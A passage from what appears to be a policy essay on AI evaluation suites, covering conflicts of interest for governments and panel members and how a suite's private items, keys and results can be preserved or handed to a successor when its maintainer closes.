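Governments have conflicts of interest too. The UK's October package pledged £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access. The laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is separate from AISI, which tests those companies' models. But the gift still gives the government a reason to avoid embarrassing the two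 companies, and a suite's annual report should mention this conflict.

Under a workable policy, each organisation involved would publish the share of its income that comes from developers, and each panel member would list recent employers, clients and shareholdings. Members would stand aside from decisions on any developer they had worked for in, for example, the past two years. The field is small, and many of the people who can write or check a hacking item have worked for a developer. Excluding them altogether might do more harm than their conflicts of interest would, so the rule should cover approval and scoring but leave them free to write items.

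### When a maintainer closes

A suite can lose its maintainer even if the organisation doesn't close. A funder may cut its budget, a company may buy it, or officials may forbid it to publish, as happened to the US centre. The centre's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also disappeared from its website in May 2026, though copies remain on a press-release service. A maintainer should therefore deposit each published result somewhere it doesn't control, such as a university archive.

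The private material is harder to protect. A successor would need the items and keys, the models' stored answers, the item difficulties, the list of anchors, the scaffolds and the record of who has seen what. The maintainer can leave an encrypted copy with another institution and specify in advance who may open it and under what circumstances. If the items belong to a private evaluator, the first contract should give the funder the right to keep using them, since a buyer or liquidator of the evaluator would have little reason to grant it later.

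The successor must also be legally allowed to hold the material. AISI and the US centre would be natural successors for each other's tests, but neither could take over items that the other's government had classified. A hazard suite could classify only the minority of items that need it, so that the rest could be transferred.

Developers may retire bridge models while nobody is running the suite, so the maintainer should spend some of its last months testing every available model on the suite, including any unfinished items. If no successor comes forward by a date set in advance, the custodian should destroy any items that are unsafe to release and publish the rest so that others can check the old scores.
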